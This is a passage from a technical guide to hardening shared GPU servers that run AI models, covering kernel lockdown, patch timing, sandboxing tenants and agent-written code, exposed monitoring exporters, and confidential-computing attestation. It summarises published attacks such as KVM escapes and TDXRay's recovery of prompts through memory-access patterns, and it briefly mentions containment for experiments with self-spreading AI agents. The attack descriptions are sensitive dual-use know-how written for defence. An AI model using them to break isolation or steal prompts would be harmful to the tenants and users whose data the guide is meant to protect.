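- It works in whole pages, usually of 4 KB. Anything else that happens to lie on the same page as a buffer is also within reach.
- It accepts the translations that some devices keep, so a compromised card could present false ones. Linux can turn this feature off, although modules such as the GH200 depend on it.
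- It makes possible the timing channel between separate GPUs described earlier, though that is no reason to switch it off.

Only the driver's developers can close the first gap, by making the driver check or copy whatever it reads from shared buffers. The operator can install their fixes and limit who may run code on the card.

### Secure boot, signed modules and lockdown

A tenant who becomes root will often try to load code into the Linux kernel to hide or to survive a restart. Three settings work together against this. With secure boot, the firmware starts only a boot loader and kernel that have a trusted signature. Module signing extends this rule to modules, which are code the kernel can load while running, including the GPU driver. Lockdown mode stops root from changing the running kernel in other ways, such as writing directly to its memory. Its stricter level, confidentiality, also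 stops root from reading secrets from the kernel.

These three settings mainly prevent a break-in from becoming permanent. They don't check whether signed code is safe, so a GPU driver with a valid signature and a serious flaw loads normally. An attacker who exploits the flaw can run code inside the kernel, where lockdown does little to restrict them. Lockdown also doesn't stop root from reading ordinary programs' memory, including the memory that holds tenant A's prompts.

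The kernel should also expose as little code to tenants as possible. A server that runs only containers doesn't need KVM, and blocking that module prevents tenants from exploiting any of its flaws. Once every required module has loaded, the administrator can forbid further loading until the next restart.

Performance counters, which record events such as cache misses, are another source of leaks. A tenant who can read them gets a cleaner signal than from timing alone. Linux can restrict access to the processor's counters, and a separate option in NVIDIA's driver reserves the GPU's counters for administrators. The driver has restricted them by default since 2019, but operators sometimes lift the restriction so that customers can tune their programs.

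The Kernel Self-Protection Project, a volunteer effort to build defences into Linux, publishes a longer list of recommended settings, including strict IOMMU mode and `mitigations=auto,nosmt`. It also recommends filling host memory with zeros when the kernel allocates or frees it. This erases leftover prompts once the serving program returns its memory, but not while the program is still running. The project also recommends disabling user namespaces, which let ordinary users create container-like environments and so reach more of the kernel's code.

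Several of these settings get in the way of GPU work:

| Setting | What it obstructs | Way round |
|---|---|---|
| Signed modules | A GPU driver compiled on the server | Sign it on a separate build machine |
| Lockdown | Tools that write directly to registers on the processor or a card | Use them during maintenance, with the server empty |
| Lockdown, confidentiality level | Tracing tools that read Linux kernel memory | Trace on a test machine |
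| No new modules after start-up | Reloading the GPU driver after a fault or an update | Restart the server |
| GPU counters for administrators only | NVIDIA's Nsight profiling tools in tenants' hands | Lend the tenant an unshared machine |
| No user namespaces | Containers that run without root, and some sandboxes | Allow them only where a tenant needs them |

A common mistake weakens the signature check in the first row. Some Linux distributions automatically compile and sign the GPU driver on the server itself, with a key stored on the same disk. An intruder with root can use that key to sign a malicious module that passes the check.

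### What the settings cost

Most protections slow the processor when a program calls the Linux kernel or when a virtual machine hands control to the host. These switches happen less often on an AI server than one might expect because, after setup, a program passes most GPU kernels to the card through memory the driver has mapped for it, without calling the Linux kernel each time.

If the GPU spends a share f of each step waiting for the host, and a setting makes the host's work slower by a share s, each step takes

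1 + f × s

times as long. With f at 10 per cent and s at 12.5 per cent, the model runs 1.25 per cent slower. A small model that answers quickly waits more on the host, so it loses more.

The best measurements for a recent setting concern VMScape. *VMSCAPE optimization for BHI variant* (Gupta, 2025) tests network transfers between a guest and its host on an Intel server processor. It compares the standard fix, which clears the whole branch predictor, with a lower-overhead fix for newer Intel processors, which clears only the history of recent branches. For supercomputing more generally, *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* (Prout, Arcand et al., 2018) found that the first round of fixes could significantly slow both artificial tests and realistic programs. Measurements on AI inference are scarce.

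| Setting | Sign that it is active | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| All processor protections | No file in `/sys/devices/system/cpu/vulnerabilities` begins with "Vulnerable" | Significant on some supercomputing work in 2018 |
| VMScape fix, whole predictor | The `vmscape` file there begins with "Mitigation" | Up to 12.5% on guest-to-host networking; 4.3% with the fastest type of virtual network card |
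| VMScape fix, branch history only | The same file | Up to 3.8%, and 2.2% with the fastest type |
| SMT off | `/sys/devices/system/cpu/smt/active` contains 0 | Not measured for inference; half the hardware threads go |
| KSM off | `/sys/kernel/mm/ksm/pages_shared` contains 0 | None expected, but more host memory in use |
| IOMMU in strict mode | The GPU's entry in `/sys/kernel/iommu_groups` has type "DMA" | Not measured for inference; probably small |
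| Lockdown | `/sys/kernel/security/lockdown` shows the chosen level in brackets | None expected |
| GPU counters for administrators only | `/proc/driver/nvidia/params` lists `RmProfilingAdminOnly: 1` | None |

When a GPU is passed through to a virtual machine, prompts and answers still cross the virtual network, but they amount to a few kilobytes per request. The 12.5 per cent figure therefore has little bearing on serving a model, though it is more relevant to loading one if the weights arrive over the same network. An operator can measure the effect of each setting by comparing tokens per second and time to first token on its own server with the setting on and off.

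### Patching

For three of the five processor attacks above, operators could have installed a Linux patch on or before the day of publication. The Hacker News (2026) dates the fix for Interrupt Injection to June, about two months before the researchers published. OSV's *CVE-2026-64507* (2026) shows that the main fix for Branch Target Reuse was public on 25 July, 66 days before the attack made the news. Attackers can work out a flaw by studying its fix, and operators who waited for news coverage would have given them about two months to do so. Operators who install every stable update would have had both fixes in good time.

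Ordinary programming errors are more urgent because they can give an attacker control of the whole host in minutes. In July 2026 researchers disclosed Januscape, a flaw in KVM that lets a virtual machine take over its host. SecurityWeek's *Linux Kernel Vulnerability Allows VM Escape on Intel and AMD Systems* reports that the flaw is 16 years old. Google paid $250,000 for it, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026), and it was one of two high-severity Linux flaws that week.

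Another escape from KVM followed in November, this time only on AMD processors. Researchers used it to read about 127 GB of memory on a host at the cloud provider DigitalOcean. TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288* traces the flaw to an incomplete fix from 2022. Corrected Linux versions came out on 17 November. Eight days later, Debian's current release had the fix, but its previous release and four supported versions of Ubuntu did not. In the same month, Linux received a fix for another flaw, which let anyone on the network crash a server without logging in.

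AI systems are also finding vulnerabilities in Linux. In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown memory error in the part of Linux that shares files over a network. Models have improved a great deal since, and they can also compare two versions of Linux to identify the flaw that an update fixes. Operators should therefore assume that attackers now need only days to turn a public fix into a working attack.

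If the operator restarts a server for updates every 90 days, the average delay before a fix takes effect is 45 days, compared with 3.5 days for weekly restarts. Restarting a GPU server disrupts its workload, though, because a large model can take many minutes to load and a training run has to resume from its last saved state.

Live patching shortens the wait for a kernel fix by replacing faulty functions in the running Linux kernel without a restart. It suits most small repairs, but can't easily handle a fix that changes how the kernel lays out its data, or one in the low-level code that many speculative-execution defences use. It doesn't update processor or GPU firmware. Linux distributors' live patches don't normally cover NVIDIA's driver either, and replacing that driver means stopping every program on the GPUs. A server with live patching can therefore appear up to date while running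 a GPU driver with known flaws, so the operator should track the driver's version separately.

Until a fix is available, the operator can sometimes switch off the faulty feature. The November escape works only if the host allows nested virtualization, in which a guest runs its own virtual machines. Few model servers need this, but some sandboxes for AI agents do, and a tenant who relies on one has to move elsewhere or wait for a fix.

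On the example server, the operator could install urgent updates within two days and all others weekly, at the evening handover, while a spare server handles tenant A's traffic. That schedule and the settings above might reduce the likelihood that tenant B takes over the host from 4 to 3, and the score from 20 to 15. A lower rating would be hard to justify while tenant B can call the GPU driver directly.

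## Keeping tenant code away from the GPU driver: containers, sandboxes and virtual machines

Tenant B's container doesn't need most of the Linux kernel. The operator can cut off its network access, hide the host's devices and block dozens of system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. But tenant B's programs need the GPU driver to use GPU 7, which tenant B rents. As Nazaraliyev and colleagues point out, even containers with their own MIG instances share that driver, so a single flaw in it could let tenant B read tenant A's prompts in host memory and take control of all eight cards.

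### What programs ask of the driver

To a program, NVIDIA's driver looks like a few special files: one for general control, one for each card and one for memory that moves between host and GPU. The program opens a file and sends it commands through a system call named ioctl. Each call carries a command number and usually the address of a block of parameters. gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), the design document for a sandbox discussed below, describes several kinds of request. A program can ask the driver to:

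- create an object, such as a block of GPU memory
- map GPU memory into the program's own address space, so that later data needs no further calls
- let the GPU use part of the program's host memory
- manage pages that move between host and GPU
- carry out one of a long list of control commands

Containers usually limit system calls with seccomp, a filter built into Linux. Seccomp can check the command number of an ioctl call but can't read parameters stored in memory. The GPU driver's control commands all share one command number, and the parameter block specifies which command to run. A filter that lets a program query the driver's version therefore allows every other control command too.

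A more capable filter could copy the parameters and inspect them before passing them on. Its developers would have to keep updating it, because NVIDIA doesn't promise to keep the interface stable between driver releases. They would also have to guess which commands customers need, because a restriction added later may break programs that already work.

Filters on a tenant's calls also miss anything that reaches the driver from the card, the route that Lin and colleagues used in GPUBreach.

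### The record since 2024

Two of the most serious escapes from GPU containers exploited the NVIDIA Container Toolkit rather than the driver. The toolkit gives a container the device files and libraries it needs to use a GPU. Part of it runs as root on the host while the container is starting, so a root process handles an image that the tenant may have built.

The security company Wiz found both flaws. NVIDIA fixed the first, CVE-2024-0132, in September 2024. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes the second, CVE-2025-23266, which the company reported at a hacking contest in Berlin on 17 May 2025. One of the toolkit's privileged start-up steps accepted settings from the container image, so a malicious image could make that step run the attacker's code as root. NVIDIA published its fix on 15 July. Operators who couldn't upgrade at once could switch off that step, which only provides compatibility with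 other CUDA versions.

| Public since | Flaw | Component | Severity, out of 10 | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | CVE-2024-0132 | Container Toolkit | 9.0 | Toolkit 1.16.2 |
| July 2025 | CVE-2025-23266 | Container Toolkit | 9.0 | Toolkit 1.17.8 |
| May 2026 | CVE-2026-24187 | GPU driver | 8.8 | May 2026 drivers |
| July 2026 | CVE-2026-47483 | DCGM Exporter, a monitoring tool | 8.2 | Exporter 4.8.2 |
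| September 2026 | CVE-2026-47574 | vGPU manager on Linux | 9.9 | September 2026 update |

In 2023 gVisor's developers observed a new batch of GPU driver flaws every three to four months. The pace has hardly changed, as GamingOnLinux (2026) dates the bulletins before May 2026 to January 2026 and October 2025, but the latest batch is far larger. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* counts 14 flaws in May, the worst of them a use-after-free error, in which software keeps using memory it has already released. On 30 September NVIDIA disclosed 114. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) puts 98 of these in the GPU driver, 63 of them high-severity. The other 16 affect vGPU software, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026). The increase may reflect better tools for finding flaws more than worse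 code, but operators still have to install the fixes.

Public records show no attacks that used the driver and toolkit flaws, but this is weak evidence that none occurred. According to MITRE, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation of the second toolkit flaw as "none" on 18 July 2025, only one day after Wiz published a working demonstration. The vulnerability database GCVE shows the same entry for the May driver flaw. heise online's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed* reported no known attacks on the flaws fixed in autumn 2025. However, attackers have exploited GPU drivers on phones, including Qualcomm's in 2023.

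Severity ratings can also mislead. In a forum post titled *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a contractor asked NVIDIA whether servers on a bank's closed network needed the May fix, since the flaw has a "local" attack vector. "Local" means the attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine, which every tenant of a shared GPU server can do. OSG (2026) rated the same batch of flaws high for its research sites.

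A smaller driver would leave less to attack. In *Glider*, Amiri Sani, Zhong and Wallach (2014) proposed moving most of the driver into a library inside each program, leaving only a small module in the operating-system kernel to keep programs apart. Metzger, Markettos and colleagues (2025) took GPU driver code out of the kernel and confined it with CHERI, a processor feature that limits which memory each piece of code can touch. GPU computing ran 6 per cent slower on average and 36.6 per cent slower at worst. Ordinary GPU servers don't have CHERI processors, so for now operators have to put a barrier in front of the driver or give each tenant a separate one.

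### Four boundaries compared

Suppose an eight-GPU server costs $16 an hour to run and each tenant needs only 10 GB of GPU memory. Splitting each card into seven MIG instances would make room for 56 tenants at about $0.29 an hour each. Giving each tenant a whole card would raise the cost to $2 an hour, and giving each a whole server would raise it to $16.

| Boundary | What the tenant can still attack | Effect on speed | Tenants per server | GPU features lost |
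|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container with a system-call filter | GPU driver, allowed parts of the Linux kernel, toolkit at start-up | Very small | 56 with MIG | Few |
| gVisor with its GPU proxy | gVisor, and the driver through the requests it forwards | "Negligible" for GPU work, according to gVisor; other system calls slow down | 8, or more with time-slicing | MIG, display functions, unsupported driver versions |
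| Lightweight virtual machine with passthrough | Hypervisor, the card and its firmware | Close to full speed once running; slower start | 8 | Sharing the card with other virtual machines; usually snapshots and live migration |
| Dedicated machine | Firmware, management controller, data-centre network | None | 1 | None |

**Container.** An operator can't assume that the system-call filter is on. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products for running AI-written code with their default settings. The container product, Daytona, had no filter on any thread they inspected. They also counted how many of 14 Linux features linked to past break-ins were reachable from inside each sandbox:

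| Product | Type | Different host system calls seen in the heavier test | Calls the filter allows | Risky features reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona | Container | 62 | No filter | 11 |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 41 | 84 | 5 |
| microsandbox | Lightweight virtual machine | 25 | No filter | 11 |
| E2B | Lightweight virtual machine | 13 | 55 | 7 |
| Arrakis | Lightweight virtual machine | 8 | Filter on 32 of 33 threads, size unknown | 12 |

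The last column makes virtual machines look worse than they are, because the features counted for them belong to the guest's kernel, while Daytona's 11 belong to the host's own Linux kernel. Arrakis has the highest count partly because it lets the guest use KVM, which few agents need. None of the test programs used a GPU, so the figures don't cover the GPU driver.

gVisor is an open-source sandbox that does much of the Linux kernel's work in an unprivileged program. When a tenant's program makes a system call, gVisor handles it and makes only a limited set of calls to the host. This protects the host from many Linux flaws. But gVisor can't replace the GPU driver, so it copies each supported driver request and passes it to the host.

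gVisor's *GPU Support* is frank about the limits of this. gVisor blocks requests that it doesn't support, so tenants can't reach flaws in those parts of the driver. A flaw in a request that it does forward, such as an ordinary memory allocation, remains open to attack. gVisor doesn't check DMA buffers either. By default it allows only computing and basic utility functions, and each extra group of functions, such as graphics or video, exposes more of the driver.

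gVisor also needs an exact match with the driver version. If NVIDIA publishes an urgent fix before gVisor supports the new driver, the operator has to wait, stop GPU work or force an untested combination. An operator should therefore check how quickly gVisor adopted the last few driver releases before relying on it. It also doesn't expose the device files that MIG mainly uses, so an operator may have to choose between gVisor and the strictest way of dividing a card.

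In a **virtual machine with passthrough**, the tenant loads its own GPU driver. A tenant that exploits a flaw in that driver gains control of its own Linux kernel, which it may well have controlled already. To reach another tenant, it has to break the hypervisor or the IOMMU, or attack through the card. Timing leaks through shared host memory also remain.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes this arrangement as containment for experiments with self-spreading AI agents. Each GPU was alone in its IOMMU group, the smallest set of devices that the IOMMU can isolate from the rest. The paper also says that cloud providers avoid passthrough for untrusted customers, but Google's cloud uses it to give virtual machines their GPUs, according to gVisor's design document.

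The hypervisor can fail too. Root.cz's *Chyba v KVM na procesorech AMD* rates the November KVM flaw 8.8 for severity and says it let a guest read and change other virtual machines' memory. The cause was again a use-after-free error. An operator can block this attack by switching off nested virtualization, which it requires, but tenants who rent GPUs still need a GPU driver.

With passthrough, the host's driver no longer runs the card, so it can't overwrite the card's memory when a tenancy ends. The operator can instead attach the card to a trusted virtual machine that clears and tests it before the next customer uses it. Passthrough also makes host memory less flexible, because the host normally has to reserve all of a guest's memory for as long as the card might access it. Some lightweight hypervisors don't support passthrough. Firecracker, which E2B uses, started without it.

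Virtual GPUs let the operator fit more virtual machines on each card, but they put NVIDIA's software back on the host, where tenants can reach it. The flaw rated 9.9 in September was in the vGPU manager, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-23284* (2025) describes an earlier flaw in the same component that a malicious guest could trigger. Passthrough is the better choice for an operator who uses virtual machines mainly to keep tenants away from NVIDIA's privileged host software.

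A **dedicated machine** removes the other tenants, and with them most of the reasons to attack the driver. The remaining tenant may still try to alter the firmware to attack whoever rents the server next, or to reach the operator's management network. $16 an hour is a small cost for protecting weights worth many millions of dollars.

On the example server, tenant B's overnight job takes up a whole card anyway, so running it in a virtual machine doesn't reduce the number of tenants the server can hold. With GPU 7 passed through to the virtual machine, the likelihood that tenant B takes over the host through the driver or Linux kernel could fall from 3 to 2, and the score from 15 to 10. A likelihood of 1 would be too low after two KVM escapes in one year. The score for careless container settings could also drop to 10. That threat would remain because an administrator can still attach the wrong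 device or share a host folder with the virtual machine.

### Code written by AI agents

Suppose tenant A starts a service in which an agent writes Python programs to analyse customers' spreadsheets. The model needs GPUs, but the programs it writes almost never do. Tenant A can keep the model on its GPU server and run the programs in lightweight virtual machines on a separate, cheaper server with no GPU, so the programs have no GPU driver to attack. The agent calls the model over the network. Each customer's job should get a new virtual machine, which the service deletes when the job ends.

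OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, supports this design by forwarding model calls to a GPU server. It can also give the agent's container direct access to the GPU while still enforcing limits on files and network connections. NVIDIA says an agent with this access "cannot escalate privileges through the GPU device". That is hard to accept, because several of the flaws in NVIDIA's own driver bulletins let an ordinary program escalate its privileges until the operator installs the fix.

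Some agents need a GPU, for example to write and test GPU kernels. For them, a virtual machine with passthrough is the best of the four options, with one customer per card and the card's memory fully cleared afterwards. gVisor is a reasonable fallback where passthrough isn't available and the customers are known. A plain container is suitable only if everything on the host belongs to the same customer and nobody would mind the agent reading it.

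Tenant A has to check the engine version inside whichever sandbox it picks. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that engine developers usually released fixes on the day a flaw became public, but some products took far longer to adopt new versions. The self-hosted edition of E2B had kept the same default version of Firecracker for 399 days. Their comparison assumes a single operator running untrusted code on its own machines, so it fits tenant A's service better than it fits a host shared by unrelated tenants.

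### Monitoring tools on the same host

A host also runs programs that monitor the GPUs, and these can undermine its other protections. NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter publishes each card's model, temperature, memory use, power consumption and errors over HTTP, for a monitoring system to collect. Between March and May 2026, the security company Lava scanned the internet for it. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* reports that Lava found more than 2,000 exposed servers with over 12,000 GPUs, belonging to nearly 300 organisations. None of the servers required a password or encrypted the data.

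About a quarter also exposed debugging pages that let anyone exhaust the exporter's memory with a flood of requests. Lava first blamed the operators, then found the same behaviour in NVIDIA's unmodified official container. NVIDIA disclosed the flaw, CVE-2026-47483, on 28 July. In current versions, the pages are off unless an administrator enables them.

An operator who relies on error counts to detect Rowhammer loses that alarm when the monitoring exporter crashes, and the flood that crashes it can also slow the models on the host. The monitoring system should therefore raise an alarm whenever readings stop arriving. Openly accessible readings can also help an attacker who doesn't crash the exporter. In one experiment, power consumption was enough for a covert channel between MIG instances, though the exporter normally updates too slowly to carry data at that rate.

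Lava found a related leak in Node Exporter, a general tool for monitoring servers. It was public on 12,096 machines with fast data-centre network adapters, and some of these machines revealed their Linux version and firmware. An attacker can compare those versions with lists of known flaws before trying to break in.

In many of these exposures, neither the provider nor the customer had taken responsibility for the exporter. The GPU cloud Voltage Park confirmed that customers had installed all 71 of the public DCGM Exporters on its network. In Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline*, Lava's co-founder Yakir Kadkoda says that customers often don't know what they are inheriting or exposing. The threat model should name the person responsible for each monitoring tool. That person should upgrade the exporter to 4.8.2 or later, keep it on a private network interface and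 let only the monitoring system connect to it. On a shared host, the firewall also has to block connections from the tenants' own containers.

### Signs of a weak boundary

A diagram may show a solid line around each tenant even though someone has opened a hole in it to make a program work. An operator can look for these signs:

| Sign | Why it matters | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A container runs in privileged mode | It can open the host's devices and escapes most other limits | Give it only the GPU it needs |
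| Host folders are visible inside | The tenant may change files that the host trusts; access to the container engine's control socket amounts to root | Mount only the tenant's own data, read-only where possible |
| Tenants share a socket to an NVIDIA service, such as MPS | One tenant's requests reach a process that also serves others | Remove the socket, or run a separate service for each tenant on its own card |
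| Metrics ports answer from a tenant's container or the internet | Anyone who connects can watch the GPUs and perhaps crash the monitoring | Restrict the port to the monitoring system |
| The `Seccomp` line in a thread's `/proc` status file is 0 | That thread has no system-call filter | Turn the filter on and check every thread |
| A supposed virtual machine reports exactly the host's Linux version | It may really be a container | Ask the provider which hypervisor it uses |
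| The tenant sees more GPUs than it rents | It can send requests to other tenants' cards | Correct the device list |

The operator should run these checks from a test container or virtual machine started exactly as a customer's would be, because the toolkit and other start-up software can add devices and folders that the configuration files don't mention.

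## Protecting a model from the machine's own operator

A virtual machine protects a tenant only if whoever runs the hypervisor is honest. The tenant can encrypt its stored files, but it has to decrypt them to run the model. Cryptographic methods avoid this by computing on encrypted data, but *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts their overhead at two to four orders of magnitude. A ten-second answer would take between about 17 minutes and 28 hours.

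Confidential computing is more practical. It relies on the processor and the GPU to keep the operator's software out, and on signed evidence that tenant A can check before sending anything secret.

### From an encrypted virtual machine to a released key

With an Intel or AMD processor and a recent NVIDIA GPU, the process has six steps:

1. The hypervisor starts a confidential virtual machine, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor and the host's Linux kernel never receive.
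2. The hypervisor passes a GPU through to the virtual machine, and the GPU starts in confidential mode. It runs only signed firmware, and a hardware firewall keeps the host out of most control registers and a protected region of GPU memory.
3. The GPU driver inside the virtual machine agrees on a secret with the card and derives session keys from it. The driver then encrypts data before placing it in a buffer in ordinary host memory, where the card collects and decrypts it. Results return the same way.
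4. The processor and the GPU each sign a report of the software and firmware they are running. This is attestation.
5. A verifier that tenant A trusts checks both reports. If they pass, tenant A's key service sends the key to the weights, encrypted so that only this virtual machine can read it.
6. The virtual machine fetches the encrypted weights, decrypts them and loads them onto the GPU.

Users can check the reports too, and encrypt their prompts so that only the virtual machine can read them.

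Tenant B still decides when the virtual machine runs and can switch it off, so none of this protects availability. The GPUs also have to support confidential mode, which NVIDIA introduced with the Hopper generation, so tenant A can't use it if the server's 80 GB cards are A100s. Tenant A's model also needs a protected link between its four GPUs, which Blackwell cards provide by encrypting NVLink traffic.

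### What a verifier checks

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes how an H100 is checked. The verifier first examines a chain of five certificates that leads from the card to NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, so a tampered driver can't substitute a false one. It also checks with NVIDIA whether any certificate has been revoked. It then checks the signature on the card's report and compares up to 64 hashes in the report with the values NVIDIA publishes for that driver and firmware. The processor's report contains similar hashes for the software in the virtual machine.

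If everything matches, genuine chips have apparently signed a description of known software. That software may still be unsafe, because a program with a serious flaw also has a valid hash.

The customer may also be connected to a different machine from the one it checked. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into attested TLS, which combines attestation with ordinary network encryption. An attacker could let a customer verify a legitimate server, then divert the encrypted data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp was among the affected systems.

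Attestation also fails if the signing key leaks. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret seed from which this key is derived. A machine can then pass as fully updated when it isn't. Tenant A should refuse Milan processors, since it can't rely on the firmware version they report.

Another attack kept the protection from starting properly without compromising the signing key. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* covers work at ETH Zurich, made public in April 2026, in which a malicious host altered the firmware that starts the machine. The processor reported that SEV-SNP was active, yet the host could read and change the virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. The attack worked every time and needed no physical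 access. The researchers confirmed it on Zen 5 processors. AMD has released firmware updates for Zen 3 to Zen 5, and a verifier should reject machines without them.

### Anthropic's design

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out how to build a whole service on this hardware. It distinguishes three parties: the model's owner, the users who supply data, and the provider that runs the machines. Each should be able to keep its secrets from the other two.

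The design has three components. The first is the inference service, where a general-purpose loader inside the protected environment decrypts the weights and runs the model. The loader contains no secrets, because anyone can inspect it. The second is a procedure for encrypting each finished model before it goes to the provider.

The third component is the environment where developers write and build the loader. All parties need to be able to read the loader's source code, but the party that builds it could still add a back door. To address this, Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer a reproducible build, which produces exactly the same file every time, so each party can build the loader and compare the results.

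Someone also has to run the key service. The provider's own service is the most convenient, but it would give tenant B a way to get the key. Tenant A could run one on its own premises, but would then have to secure the service and write the attestation checks correctly. A third option is to generate and keep the key inside the protected environment, as RAND's two highest security levels require.

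Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the remaining risks into systemic ones, which come from the hardware and software that every such service relies on, and introduced ones, which come from how a team builds its own service:

| Risk | Kind | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the processor's or GPU's isolation | Systemic | Install fixes quickly; refuse chips that have no fix |
| A supplier delivers tampered parts | Systemic | Hard for a tenant to detect |
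| The key service accepts a virtual machine in debug mode, whose memory the host can read | Introduced | Reject any report that shows debug mode |
| The key service still accepts an old loader with a known flaw | Introduced | Remove the old version's hash at once |
| Someone edits the key service's access rules | Introduced | Limit who can edit them, log every use, and keep the service offline when nobody needs it |
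| An intruder alters the loader during the build | Introduced | Compare independent builds |

An old loader with a flaw is dangerous because tenant B may have kept a copy. Tenant B could start that copy, pass attestation, receive the key and then exploit the flaw. Tenant A can prevent this and the other introduced risks itself, but for most systemic risks it has to wait for the manufacturers.

### What outsiders could examine

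*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by Gu and other researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, examines NVIDIA's confidential mode on a single H100 in a server with AMD processors. NVIDIA publishes the source code of part of its driver, so the researchers could modify that part and record what passed between the virtual machine and the card. They couldn't inspect the GPU's firmware or NVIDIA's closed CUDA software, and their server didn't support confidential mode across several GPUs.

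Researchers first tested the firewall by reading the card's register space from the host. About 333,000 of 4.2 million positions returned a non-zero value with confidential mode off, compared with 1,042 with it on. NVIDIA hasn't documented what those positions do, so outsiders can't tell whether they reveal anything useful.

The researchers then followed six kinds of traffic between the virtual machine and the card:

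| Traffic | What the host could still see or change |
|---|---|
| Driver commands to the card's control processor | Command contents encrypted, but queue positions readable and changeable, so the host might repeat, reorder or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through that processor | The approximate size of large transfers, from their timing |
| Reports of memory faults | That a fault had occurred |
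| Pages moving between host and GPU | Some queue data and completion signals |
| Clearing of freed memory | When clearing took place; possibly a false signal that it had finished |
| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown, because NVIDIA's code is closed |

The researchers found no way to read the contents of the transfers they could examine. They could only reason about how NVIDIA ought to protect the traffic in the last row, which is a large gap because weights, prompts and GPU kernels all travel that way. They reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the remaining queue data and hiding the timing differences.

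### What it costs

Forough and colleagues put the overhead of confidential computing on the H100 at 4 to 8 per cent, depending on the workload. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives more detailed measurements for the H100's successor, the B200. Asad and Grunseid, who both work at the company Confidential.ai, ran each workload on the same server with confidential computing on and off.

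| Workload | B200 GPUs | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters, mostly decode | 4 | About 1.5% |
| The same model | 8 | About 3% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion parameters | 1 | About 2% |
| Qwen3-8B, unmodified SGLang | 1 | 35–39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang | 1 | Under 1% |
| Training models of 41 and 43 billion parameters | 8 | 10–13% |

The GPU calculates as fast as before, but communication with it takes longer. Launching one GPU kernel took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.5, because the command has to pass through an encrypted channel. In a simulated decode step with 181 launches, this and similar delays made the step take 2.4 times as long. The slowdown fell to 4 per cent when the software recorded all the launches once and sent them to the GPU as a single unit. Serving software that doesn't do this can lose a third of its speed, so an operator should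 check for this before blaming the hardware.

Encrypting traffic between GPUs causes most of the performance loss in training, where the cards exchange far more data. Loading a model also takes longer. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work in which switching between models was slower in confidential mode. But each B200 can receive about 10 GB of encrypted data per second, so tenant A's 35 GB per card would load in about 3.5 seconds once the weights were in the virtual machine's memory.

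Asad and Grunseid didn't measure attestation or the start of the virtual machine, and they didn't test whether the protection works.

### TDXRay: reading prompts through memory accesses

Encryption hides the contents of memory but not which parts of it a program uses. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues showed in *TDXRay* that a malicious host can exploit this to recover prompts from a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX.

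The leak occurs during tokenization, when the serving software looks up each token of the prompt in a table whose entries have fixed places in memory. The host still manages the virtual machine's memory, so it can see which pages the program touches, and cache timing narrows each access to 64 bytes. An attacker who knows the table's layout can turn these accesses back into text.

Finding the table took about six hours, during which the attacker sent its own prompts and watched where the lookups went. The layout then stayed the same until the serving program restarted. From then on, the attacker needed to observe each prompt only once:

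| Result over 500 tests | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the original question | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 | 316 |
| Full credit card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| US Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |

For the first two rows, a second language model cleaned up the recovered text. The victim ran llama.cpp in a virtual machine with one processor core, and the researchers had already located the table. A server that tokenizes many prompts at once would probably be harder to spy on. A user would hardly notice the attack, since tokenizing a question under observation took 62 milliseconds with Llama and 346 with Gemma.

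Running the model on a confidential GPU wouldn't help, because tokenization normally runs on the CPU. Keeping the weights secret wouldn't help either, because the attacker needs only the model's vocabulary, and a private model adapted from a public one usually keeps the public vocabulary. Hornetz and colleagues didn't test AMD processors, but they note that AMD, like Intel, excludes this kind of observation from its threat model.

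Tenant A can fix the leak in software with a data-oblivious table, which accesses memory the same way for every token. In a test, lookups became 52 to 369 times slower but still took only microseconds. Even at 10 microseconds per token, a 3,000-token prompt would take only 30 milliseconds. The step that turns the model's answer back into text needs the same protection, because Hornetz and colleagues outline a version of the attack that steals responses.

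Restarting the serving program every few hours would make the attacker start again, but the researchers also describe faster ways to find the table. In November 2025 they notified Intel and several companies that rely on confidential computing for private inference, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

### Equipment on the memory bus

An operator can also attack the hardware directly, for example with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a server's memory module and its slot on the motherboard. The interposer can record or interfere with everything that passes between them.

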